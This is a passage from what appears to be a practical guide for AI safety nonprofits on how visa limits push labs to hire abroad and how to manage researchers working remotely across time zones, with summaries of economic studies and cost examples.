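Anthropic is also expanding in American cities, where its foreign staff need the same visas as in San Francisco. In July 2026 it announced plans to double its New York staff to 1,000 within the year, according to TMTPost's *消息称Anthropic扩张美国纽约办公室，员工规模将翻番至1000人*. New York was already its largest office outside San Francisco. In September it announced an expansion in Cambridge, Massachusetts (Petersen, 2026, *Anthropic announces expansion in Cambridge after ex-employee critsizes AI companies*). A company growing this quickly will open and enlarge offices in many places, so the foreign ones shouldn't all be attributed to visas.

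### What companies did when the H-1B cap fell

The best evidence that visa limits can move jobs abroad comes from the economist Britta Glennon. Her 2020 paper, *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, examines whether American multinationals hired more people in their foreign branches and subsidiaries when they could not get H-1B visas.

Glennon combined visa records with confidential government surveys of 2,263 US multinationals from 1994 to 2014. Companies that apply for many visas may also be growing quickly abroad for other reasons, such as new customers, so simply comparing companies would not show the effect of visa limits. She instead used two events that changed the supply of visas and that no single company chose.

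The first event was the fall in the H-1B cap from 195,000 to 65,000 in fiscal year 2004. Companies had never reached the higher cap, so before 2004 they could generally get the visas they asked for. Glennon measured each company's dependence on the H-1B by dividing its visa applications in 2001 by its number of US employees. She counted applications to the Department of Labor, the first stage of the process, because the government doesn't limit how many a company can file. Her count therefore includes everyone the company wanted, even those it later failed to get.

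She then compared how the companies' foreign employment changed. In simplified form, her equation is:

ln(E) = firm effect + country effect + year effect + β × D × P + error

E is the number of people a company employs in a given foreign country in a given year, and D is the company's dependence on the H-1B in 2001. P is 0 before the cap fell and 1 from 2004 onwards. The three effects remove stable differences between companies and countries, as well as changes that affect everyone in the same year. β then measures how much more the dependent companies grew abroad after the cap fell.

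In one version, D is 1 for the most dependent companies and 0 for those that had filed no applications. The fall in the cap led the most dependent companies to increase their foreign employment by 27% more than those that had filed none. Glennon also compared each company's foreign employment in later years with its 2001 level. A company one percentage point more dependent than average increased its foreign employment by an extra 3% to 8%, or about 35 to 90 people at a foreign operation of average size.

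Glennon found no significant difference in expansion between dependent companies and others before the cap fell. The gap appeared from 2005, and it remained when she compared companies in the same industry and accounted for their earlier growth. The collapse of the technology boom in the early 2000s could still have affected some companies differently from others in their industry, which is one reason for a second test.

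For that test she used the lotteries of April 2007 and April 2008, when employers filed far more petitions than the cap allowed and the government selected among them at random. On average, the multinationals won 46% of the visas they sought in the first year and 53% in the second, but some did much better than others. Two companies that made the same number of applications could end up with different numbers of staff because one was luckier. Glennon compared companies' later growth abroad with the number of visas they had wanted and not received, controlling for how many they had applied for.

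Both tests gave broadly the same result. On average, a company hired 0.4 people abroad for every visa rejection, and the most globalised companies hired 0.9. Companies expanded existing foreign operations and opened in new countries. The extra jobs were mostly in research and development, with some evidence of growth in other work.

The growth was concentrated in Canada, India and China. Most H-1B workers come from India and China, so a company could hire the same kind of people there that it had wanted to bring to the United States. Canada made it easier to bring such workers in from other countries.

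### Would an AI lab do the same?

The case that the cap moved jobs abroad is strong because two quite different tests support it. It is less clear how far the numbers apply to a frontier lab in 2026. Glennon studied companies that were already multinationals, and her data end in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The effect in the first test came almost entirely from companies with at least 16 H-1B applications for every 1,000 US employees, and a lab may or may not be that heavy a user.

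A lab may respond less than these companies did, because it can offer salaries that improve its odds in the lottery and its best-known researchers may qualify for an O-1. Glennon notes that companies prefer to do their most important research near headquarters, because distance makes it harder to pass on unwritten knowledge and protect secrets. These reasons are unusually strong for a lab with an unreleased model.

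Frontier labs may add more jobs abroad per visa rejection than the average company. Few people can do some kinds of frontier research, so a lab can't easily replace a researcher who loses the visa lottery with an American applicant. An organisation with a dozen foreign offices also already has managers, payroll and perhaps a sponsor licence in several countries, so its response may be closer to that of Glennon's globalised companies, which added 0.9 jobs abroad per rejection.

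By a rough calculation, visas are unlikely to account for most of the growth in London. Anthropic's new building has room for about 600 more people than it employed there in April 2026. At Glennon's rates of 0.4 to 0.9 jobs per visa rejection, it would take about 670 to 1,500 rejections to produce 600 jobs. Even 670 seems implausible for a company that had about 5,000 employees worldwide in November. Some of the desks may stay empty for years, and Glennon's rates may be wrong for AI labs, but they would have to be very wrong to change this conclusion.

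The same rates could matter much more in a small office. At the higher rate, 20 rejections would produce 18 jobs, nearly as many as there are AI developers who list themselves in Zurich, though the jobs could be in other cities. Glennon counts extra jobs and doesn't follow individuals, so the people hired may not be the ones who were refused visas. A lab that loses an Indian engineer in San Francisco could hire a British one in London instead.

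Her results also can't be applied directly to the $100,000 payment. In 2004 a company shut out by the cap could not get a visa at any price, but with the payment it could get one by spending more. A small nonprofit might be unable to afford $100,000, while a lab might treat it as part of the cost of hiring. To measure the payment's effect, economists will have to separate it from the effects of the new wage-based lottery, the court orders that suspended the payment and the AI industry's rapid growth, all within about a year.

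### Zifan Wang's move to London

Zifan Wang's case shows how a visa refusal can send a safety researcher to an existing overseas office. Wang had worked at Meta since September 2025 on AI safety, attacking models to find their weaknesses, and making AI agents more robust, according to The Org's *Zifan Wang*. He had earlier worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and had a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University.

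In a post quoted in NDTV's *Unexpected And Crazy*, Wang wrote that he could not immediately return to the United States after visiting family and friends in China the month before, because officials had refused him the O-1 visa stamp he needed. He had studied and worked in the United States for about seven years. He was moving from San Francisco to London, and looked forward to meeting people there who worked on AI and AI safety. The story was in the news by 28 January 2026 (Gupta, 2026, *What is ‘genius visa’, held by Meta scientist denied US re-entry*).

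Wang says he was refused a visa stamp, which a traveller needs before flying. NDTV's headline, that the United States denied him re-entry, could suggest instead that border officers turned him back at an airport. Wang gave no reason for the refusal, so it is impossible to say whether it was related to his research, his nationality or a paperwork problem.

The O-1 is a separate visa from the H-1B, so neither the H-1B lottery nor the $100,000 payment was involved. A lab that uses the O-1 to avoid the lottery still depends on a consulate's decision each time a researcher needs a new visa stamp.

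Wang's post did not say whether he would stay at Meta, though NDTV reported that he was moving to continue his work. Meta already had a London office, so his case can't explain why it opened one, but it does show the value of having one. A researcher in this position could keep working for the same employer and after a year might be able to transfer to the United States on an L-1 visa, although a consulate could refuse that too.

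A small nonprofit with no foreign entity would have fewer options. If one of its researchers couldn't return from China, it might be unable to let them use a partner lab's systems from there, and it would have to find a third country where they could lawfully live and work. Before booking a flight, the researcher should ask an immigration lawyer whether they will need a new visa stamp, and agree with the nonprofit on where they would work, who would employ them and how long it would keep paying them if the consulate refused the visa.

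## Keeping a research team together across countries

A nonprofit that has found a lawful way to employ a researcher abroad still has to make them part of the team. The first difficulty is usually working hours.

### How many hours two cities share

If two people work the same local hours, their working days overlap by the length of the working day minus the time difference, counting the shorter way round the clock. Berkeley and London are eight hours apart for most of the year, so colleagues working 9 to 5 in the two cities share no working time, because the London day ends just as the Berkeley day starts. Warsaw and Zurich are nine hours ahead of Berkeley, so people there finish an hour before the Berkeley day starts.

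Someone has to shift their hours to create any overlap. For Berkeley and Warsaw to share two hours, the two sides must shift by a total of three, one to close the gap between their working days and two for the conversation. If the Berkeley team starts at eight in the morning, the researcher in Warsaw can finish at seven in the evening instead of eight.

The United States and Europe change their clocks on different dates, so the time difference between them shrinks by an hour for a few weeks each year. In 2027 this will happen from 14 to 28 March and from 31 October to 7 November. During those weeks London and Berkeley will share one working hour.

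Some employers ask for far more overlap than this. FAR.AI's *Recruiter* advert allowed remote work with at least five hours' overlap with US Pacific or Central time. The table shows what a five-hour overlap would mean in winter for someone whose colleagues work 9 to 5 in Berkeley.

| City | Hours ahead of Berkeley | Five hours' overlap with Berkeley | Hours shared with London if both work 9 to 5 |
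|---|---|---|---|
| London | 8 | 5 p.m. to 10 p.m. | |
| Zurich and Warsaw | 9 | 6 p.m. to 11 p.m. | 7 |
| Lagos | 9 | 6 p.m. to 11 p.m. | 7 |
| Bangalore | 13.5 | 10.30 p.m. to 3.30 a.m. | 2.5 |
| Singapore | 16 | 4 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 0 |

Central time is easier for Europeans than Pacific time because the workday starts two hours earlier. A five-hour overlap starting at 9 a.m. Central would run from 3 to 8 p.m. in London and from 4 to 9 p.m. in Warsaw. A candidate should therefore ask which colleagues they must overlap with, as well as for how long.

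Epoch AI sets a looser limit, warning applicants in *Expression of Interest* that they may have to attend meetings during working hours anywhere from UTC−8 to UTC+1 (in winter, from California to central Europe). In London those hours run from 8 a.m. to 1 a.m. Few people would have meetings throughout that period, and a researcher in Bangalore could meet European colleagues in the afternoon.

### What happens when overlap shrinks

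In *Working Around the Clock*, Jasmina Chauvin, Prithwiraj Choudhury and Tommy Pan Fang used clock changes to measure how time zones affect communication. They followed 12,038 employees of a large multinational company. When one city changed its clocks, they compared pairs of colleagues who lost shared hours with pairs whose overlap stayed the same. The study compares offices with each other, so it doesn't test working from home.

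On average, the affected pairs lost 1.1 of their 5.7 hours of overlap, or about 19%, but their calls, meetings and other live communication fell by only 11%. People made up some of the difference outside office hours, defined as before 8 a.m. or after 6 p.m.

Pairs of workers who both did non-routine work had no statistically significant fall in total live communication. Their conversations outside office hours rose by 21%, and such conversations between managers and their direct reports rose by about 30%. Research is non-routine work, so a nonprofit could easily overlook the burden of a time difference, because the meetings still take place but the researcher gives up their evening for them.

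Some people can take early or late calls more easily than others. *Working Around the Clock* reports that men had 13.9% of their live communication outside office hours, and women 8.8%. It also quotes an employee from earlier research whose bus home left only at 6 p.m. and 9 p.m., so a call that ended at 6.30 meant waiting until 9. A manager in Berkeley should ask about such constraints before choosing a regular meeting time.

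These results may understate the problem for Berkeley and Warsaw, where normal working hours don't overlap at all. Every live conversation falls outside someone's working day, and the researcher can give up only so many evenings.

The same researchers found in an earlier draft, *The Effects of Temporal Distance on Intra-Firm Communication* (2020), that the company's inventors were less likely to patent with colleagues in more distant time zones. This is only a correlation, and inventors may have had other reasons to work with people nearby. The researchers suggest spreading teams from north to south instead of from east to west. Mexico City, one or two hours ahead of Berkeley, would fit this advice, but the advice is little help if the nonprofit wants to hire someone who lives in Warsaw.

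A colleague on the American east coast can help link the parts of the team, because they share five working hours with Berkeley, three with London and two with Warsaw. Chauvin and colleagues cite research in which people who did this produced less but better work. The nonprofit should count this linking as part of the person's job and leave time for it.

### What a team loses by working apart

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) studied software engineers at a large online retailer whose colleagues had to review their code before it went live. Some teams sat together in one building, and others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked remotely, so this difference disappeared. The researchers could separate the effect of sitting together from the other effects of the pandemic by comparing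 how feedback changed in the two groups.

The feedback data cover 1,055 engineers. Sitting near the whole team increased the comments an engineer received by 18.3%, or about 1.5 comments for each piece of code. The comments lost when teammates sat apart were disproportionately the useful ones. Feedback from people outside the team didn't change in the same way, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because the teams did different kinds of work. This part of the study compares teams in one building with teams split between two, but engineers in the split teams received no more feedback than those whose teammates were in other states.

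While the offices were open, colleagues in the same building also exchanged 14.5% less feedback if even one member of their team worked elsewhere. When one person couldn't attend a meeting in person, the whole team usually joined by video, and Emanuel and colleagues suspect that this weakened contact between those in the office. They saw a similar decline when a distant new hire joined a team that had sat together, but this result is less certain because it rests on only 16 teams.

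The effects were largest for young engineers, new staff and women. There was no detectable effect on feedback among people who were neither young nor new to the company. Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their team, probably because they spent more time helping others. After the company called staff back to the office for three days a week in 2023, engineers whose whole team was in the same city became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce serious bugs than those on scattered teams. This is a large difference, since only about 3.5% of code changes had such bugs.

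A nonprofit should therefore worry less about remotely hiring an experienced researcher than a recent graduate. But experienced researchers are more likely to qualify for an O-1 visa, so many of the people a nonprofit has to employ abroad will be early in their careers.

Working from home for part of the week seems to do much less harm. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a six-month randomised trial with 1,612 employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. Employees with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came in every day. In the hybrid group, 4.8% quit, compared with 7.2% of the others. The researchers found no difference in promotions or performance reviews over the next two years, and the engineers in both groups wrote similar amounts of code.

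The trial compares full-time office work with a hybrid week in which everyone was still together on three days, so a nonprofit can't use it to judge whether someone could work from Warsaw all year. The staff had also been at Trip.com for 6.4 years on average, compared with 1.4 years for the retailer's engineers before its offices closed. Distance mostly hurt newcomers at the retailer, so this difference in tenure makes the two studies easier to reconcile.

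Remote work can also weaken contact between teams. In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Holtz and colleagues studied Microsoft's move to remote work in March 2020, using data on about 61,000 American employees from December 2019 to June 2020, according to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?*. The researchers estimated the pandemic's effect from changes in the behaviour of employees who had already worked from home, then subtracted it from the change among those who had just left the office.

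Yang and colleagues found that when employees moved to remote work, the share of collaboration time they spent with people in other parts of the company fell by about 25%. Meeting and call hours fell by 5%, while email and instant messages increased. Many of these changes came as much from having remote colleagues as from working remotely. The study compares office and remote work over only a few months, during a crisis, and measures communication rather than results.

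A small nonprofit's staff in Berkeley may hear about useful research over lunch with people from other organisations. A researcher in Warsaw won't learn what was said unless somebody passes it on.

### New ideas at a distance

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, by Lin, Frey and Wu, compares research teams whose members were all in one city with teams spread over several, using about 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patent applications from 1976 to 2020. This is closer to the situation of a nonprofit with researchers in two countries than a comparison of home and office work would be, but the data don't show how often people met or whether they worked in an office.

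Lin and colleagues identified breakthroughs using a score based on later citations. The score rises when later papers cite a work without citing the earlier research it relied on, and falls when they cite both. It runs from −1 to 1, and they call a paper disruptive if it scores above zero. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 human genome paper scores slightly below zero. Most people would call both important, so a low score doesn't mean that research is poor.

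The share of disruptive papers fell from 28% for teams in one city to 22% for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. But distant teams also differ in size, field and experience. In a comparison of papers by the same authors that controlled for these and other differences, the share fell only from 20.4% to 19.5%. This smaller fall, about 4% in relative terms, is the better estimate for a nonprofit to use. Papers by distant teams also received more citations on average.

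Distance had a bigger effect on how teams divided the work. Lin and colleagues examined nearly 90,000 papers that stated each author's contribution. They found that the same scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of cases when they worked in one city and 51% when they worked at a distance. Junior authors were particularly likely to miss out on this role when they worked remotely with much better-known colleagues. A remote researcher could therefore publish regularly and still have little say in what the team studies.

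Video calls may be part of the reason. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly paired 602 people in a laboratory and asked each pair to think of creative uses for a product, either in the same room or by video. The video pairs produced significantly fewer ideas but were at least as good at choosing the best one, according to Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity*. People on video spent more time looking at their partner and less time looking around the room, and those who looked around more had more ideas.

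Brucks and Levav found the same pattern among engineers at a telecommunications company. Nature Asia reports a sample of 1,490 people at five sites in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia. The experiments compare single meetings in person and by video, so they don't show what happens when colleagues know each other well and have months to develop an idea. Still, they give a nonprofit a reason to save brainstorming for visits and choose between the resulting ideas by video.

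### Does safety research need everyone in one room?

Early in 2022 Robert, a software engineer in Los Angeles, asked *Do any AI alignment orgs hire remotely?* on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers discuss their work. Robert was willing to travel about 10% of the time and found few suitable jobs. *My thoughts on direct work and joining LessWrong*, which Robert posted a few months later, says that Robert had since taken a job with Lightcone, the Berkeley organisation that runs the forum.

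Robert had become more doubtful about remote work. The argument is that a team loses more by working remotely when its task is less clearly defined. People can work apart on a well-defined task because they don't need to talk much to complete it. In AI safety, a team often has to work out what the task should be, so its members need to share a lot of background and change direction quickly, and a small organisation has few managers who could keep everyone informed.

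A developer on the LessWrong team, which then had three people, guessed that working remotely would mean a loss of perhaps 30–40% if the team only built features, as an established software company does. The developer expected a bigger loss on the research and planning that took up much of the team's time, but considered LessWrong an extreme case. These are one person's estimates, though they are consistent with the finding by Lin and colleagues about who conceives research. METR also strongly prefers technical staff to work in person, but does not entirely rule out remote work.

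Others on the forum objected that safety organisations were turning away people they needed. One commenter, who wanted to stay in Australia for family reasons, looked for remote safety work each time they changed jobs but always ended up applying machine learning in industry instead. *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?* argued that moving can destroy almost all of a person's social ties, so some talented people will never do it. A reply pointed out that funding for independent research is a poor substitute for most people, who work better in a team.

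Other organisations work remotely. The Centre for Effective Altruism described itself as remote-first when it advertised engineering jobs in reply to the 2022 question. Its engineers worked with the LessWrong team on the forum's software, so some of the work on LessWrong was already done across locations. Epoch AI has built its databases and published its research on AI trends as a fully remote institute.

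Epoch's example shows that remote organisations can do useful work, but nobody knows whether Epoch would have done better in one building. A database of AI models is also easier to divide into separate tasks than an attempt to find a new way of making AI systems safe, so both sides could be right about the work they know best.

For someone who can't get a visa, comparing remote work with office work may be irrelevant. Robert could move from Los Angeles to Berkeley without a visa, but the researcher in Bangalore needs one and can't get it. The nonprofit therefore has to compare hiring that researcher remotely with hiring the next-best person who can come to Berkeley, or with hiring nobody.

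Suppose the researcher would contribute 100 units of work a year in Berkeley and 35% less from abroad, and that each of four colleagues loses 3 units to extra coordination. The remote hire then adds 100 − 35 − 12 = 53 units. If salaries are similar, the nonprofit should prefer a local candidate who would add more than 53, and otherwise hire the researcher remotely. If the researcher loses only 10% and each colleague one unit, the remote hire adds 86. These numbers are guesses, but even in the pessimistic case, hiring remotely is better than leaving the job empty, provided the work is worth what it costs.

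### Work that remote staff cannot see

A lab that gives an outside team confidential access may limit that access to particular computers, an approved office, or named people. The reasons can include the risk of laptop theft, the laws of the country where the researcher lives, and US export controls, which can apply to technology that an American organisation shares with someone abroad.

Organisations rarely publish the details of these restrictions. "Access to frontier models" could mean sending questions to an unreleased model over an ordinary internet connection, or examining the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A lab is likely to guard the weights much more closely. Candidates therefore have to ask which kind of access the job needs, whether they would have it from home, and whether that could change with the next contract.

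If the researcher in Warsaw can't get access to a lab's unreleased model, the nonprofit can sometimes divide the work. The researcher designs a test and tries it on a model that anyone can download. A colleague in Berkeley then runs it on the unreleased model and sends back whatever results the lab allows. Once the lab releases the model, the researcher can repeat the test and study the results directly.

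This works for tests that need little adjustment. It is much slower if the unreleased model does something strange and the researcher has to guess why without reading its answers. The researcher may also have to put their name on a paper while relying on a colleague's summary. The person with access should probably lead such a project, unless the lab agrees to share enough for both to check the results.

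Such restrictions can change the job over time. The researcher may begin by designing experiments and end up maintaining the software that other people use to run them. The researcher may also be left out of informal discussions, because colleagues can't remember what is confidential and find it safer to say nothing. The nonprofit can reduce this problem by keeping confidential work in a separate channel, so that the team can discuss everything else openly.

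A remote researcher needs at least one substantial project that they can see from beginning to end. Work on public models is a natural choice, and the researcher can usually publish it. If the nonprofit can't offer such a project, it should say so before the researcher leaves their current job.

### Ways to organise the work

It helps to have at least two people in the same place if they work on the same subject. They can review each other's work during the day and solve small problems without waiting for colleagues in Berkeley. Two researchers in Warsaw on unrelated projects would benefit less. Regular joint work there could strengthen the case that the nonprofit has a permanent establishment in Poland, so it should take tax advice before arranging this.

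Where possible, one site should run a whole project, including choosing the question. Lin and colleagues advise giving projects that aim at breakthroughs to people in one place, and more incremental projects to distributed teams. A single researcher in Warsaw, for example, could run a small project alone for six months instead of handling one part of a Berkeley project.

Slow answers are a good reason to divide work this way. If a researcher in Warsaw asks a question at 10 a.m., a colleague who starts at 9 a.m. in Berkeley sees it at 6 p.m. Warsaw time, and the researcher reads the answer the next morning. Three rounds of questions take three days, while two people in an office could deal with them before lunch. The researcher therefore needs authority to make ordinary decisions, and a second task to work on while waiting for answers.

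Colleagues in Berkeley should write down decisions on the day they make them, including the reasons and who is responsible. A few sentences are enough for most decisions. Meeting recordings are a poor substitute, since a researcher abroad would have to watch an hour of video to find the two minutes that matter.

Emanuel and colleagues' findings on distant teammates suggest that if every conversation in Berkeley moves to video for one person, the office staff may talk to each other less. The team could keep short daily meetings in person, send the researcher a note afterwards, and hold a longer video call twice a week. The researcher should also have a regular call with one colleague who knows the project well. Important decisions have to wait for the team video call, or the researcher will only hear about them once they are final.

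Long visits are most useful near the start of a job, when the researcher has the most to learn. Two weeks gives people time to discuss a problem, try something and discuss it again. The United States limits what visitors may do, so the nonprofit needs immigration advice on the planned activities. If the researcher can't get a visitor visa, their manager and a colleague can travel to them.

Retreats are harder to arrange because everyone has to be able to enter the host country, and some also need permission to return to the country where they work. A Polish citizen can usually visit the United States without a visa, while an Indian citizen needs one. Holding the retreat in Europe may help the remote staff, but a foreign researcher who works in Berkeley could be stuck abroad without a new US visa stamp, as Zifan Wang was. The organiser should ask everyone privately about their passport, residence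 permit and visa before booking anything.

| Practice | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Two or more people in one place | They rarely discuss each other's work, or they stop telling Berkeley what they have decided |
| One site owns a whole project | The researcher regularly loses a day waiting for permission |
| Written decisions | The researcher learns about a change of plan from a draft paper or new code |
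| Shared meetings | The same person always has the late call, or attends but hardly speaks |
| Long visits | The visitor spends most of the time working alone |
| Retreats | The same person joins by video every time |

A manager should check for these signs every few months and ask the researcher which discussions they are missing. If several signs appear at once, more calls probably won't fix the problem. The researcher may need a different project, a colleague nearby or a job at an office they can legally move to.

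### A year's travel for one researcher

In its *Recruiter* advert, FAR.AI promised to pay for work trips, and a nonprofit that does the same has to budget for them. Suppose the Berkeley nonprofit plans two long visits to the hub and two retreats in Europe for its Warsaw researcher, and a week in Warsaw for the researcher's manager. The prices below are assumptions, and the nonprofit should replace them with current quotes.

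| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two visits to Berkeley | 2 × ($1,100 flight + 14 nights at $270 for hotel, food and transport) | $9,760 |
| Two retreats | 2 × ($400 flight + 5 nights at $300) | $3,800 |
| Manager's visit to Warsaw | $1,100 flight + 7 nights at $180 | $2,360 |
| Reserve for higher fares, insurance and visas | 10% of the above | $1,592 |
| **Total** | | **$17,512** |

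This is about 14% of the $122,300 a year that the nonprofit in the earlier example would pay to employ the researcher through an EOR. The researcher would be away for 38 nights and about 28 working days, close to the 10% of working time that the engineer in Los Angeles offered to spend travelling. Someone with young children might not be able to travel this much, so the nonprofit should agree on the amount with the candidate before making an offer.

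Accommodation in Berkeley is the easiest cost to reduce. A room at $100 a night instead of $200 would save $2,800, or $3,080 including the reserve. One visit to Berkeley and one retreat would cost about $7,500. If the nonprofit could afford only that, it should schedule the visit for the researcher's first few months.

If a researcher in Bangalore can't get a US visitor visa, two colleagues could fly there from Berkeley for two weeks, twice a year. At $1,400 per flight and $140 per person per night, those visits would cost $13,440 and replace both the trips to Berkeley and the manager's week in Warsaw. With $700 flights to the two retreats and the same 10% reserve, the total would be about $19,600. The nonprofit would pay only about $2,100 more than for Warsaw, but the two colleagues would each spend four weeks of the year in Bangalore.
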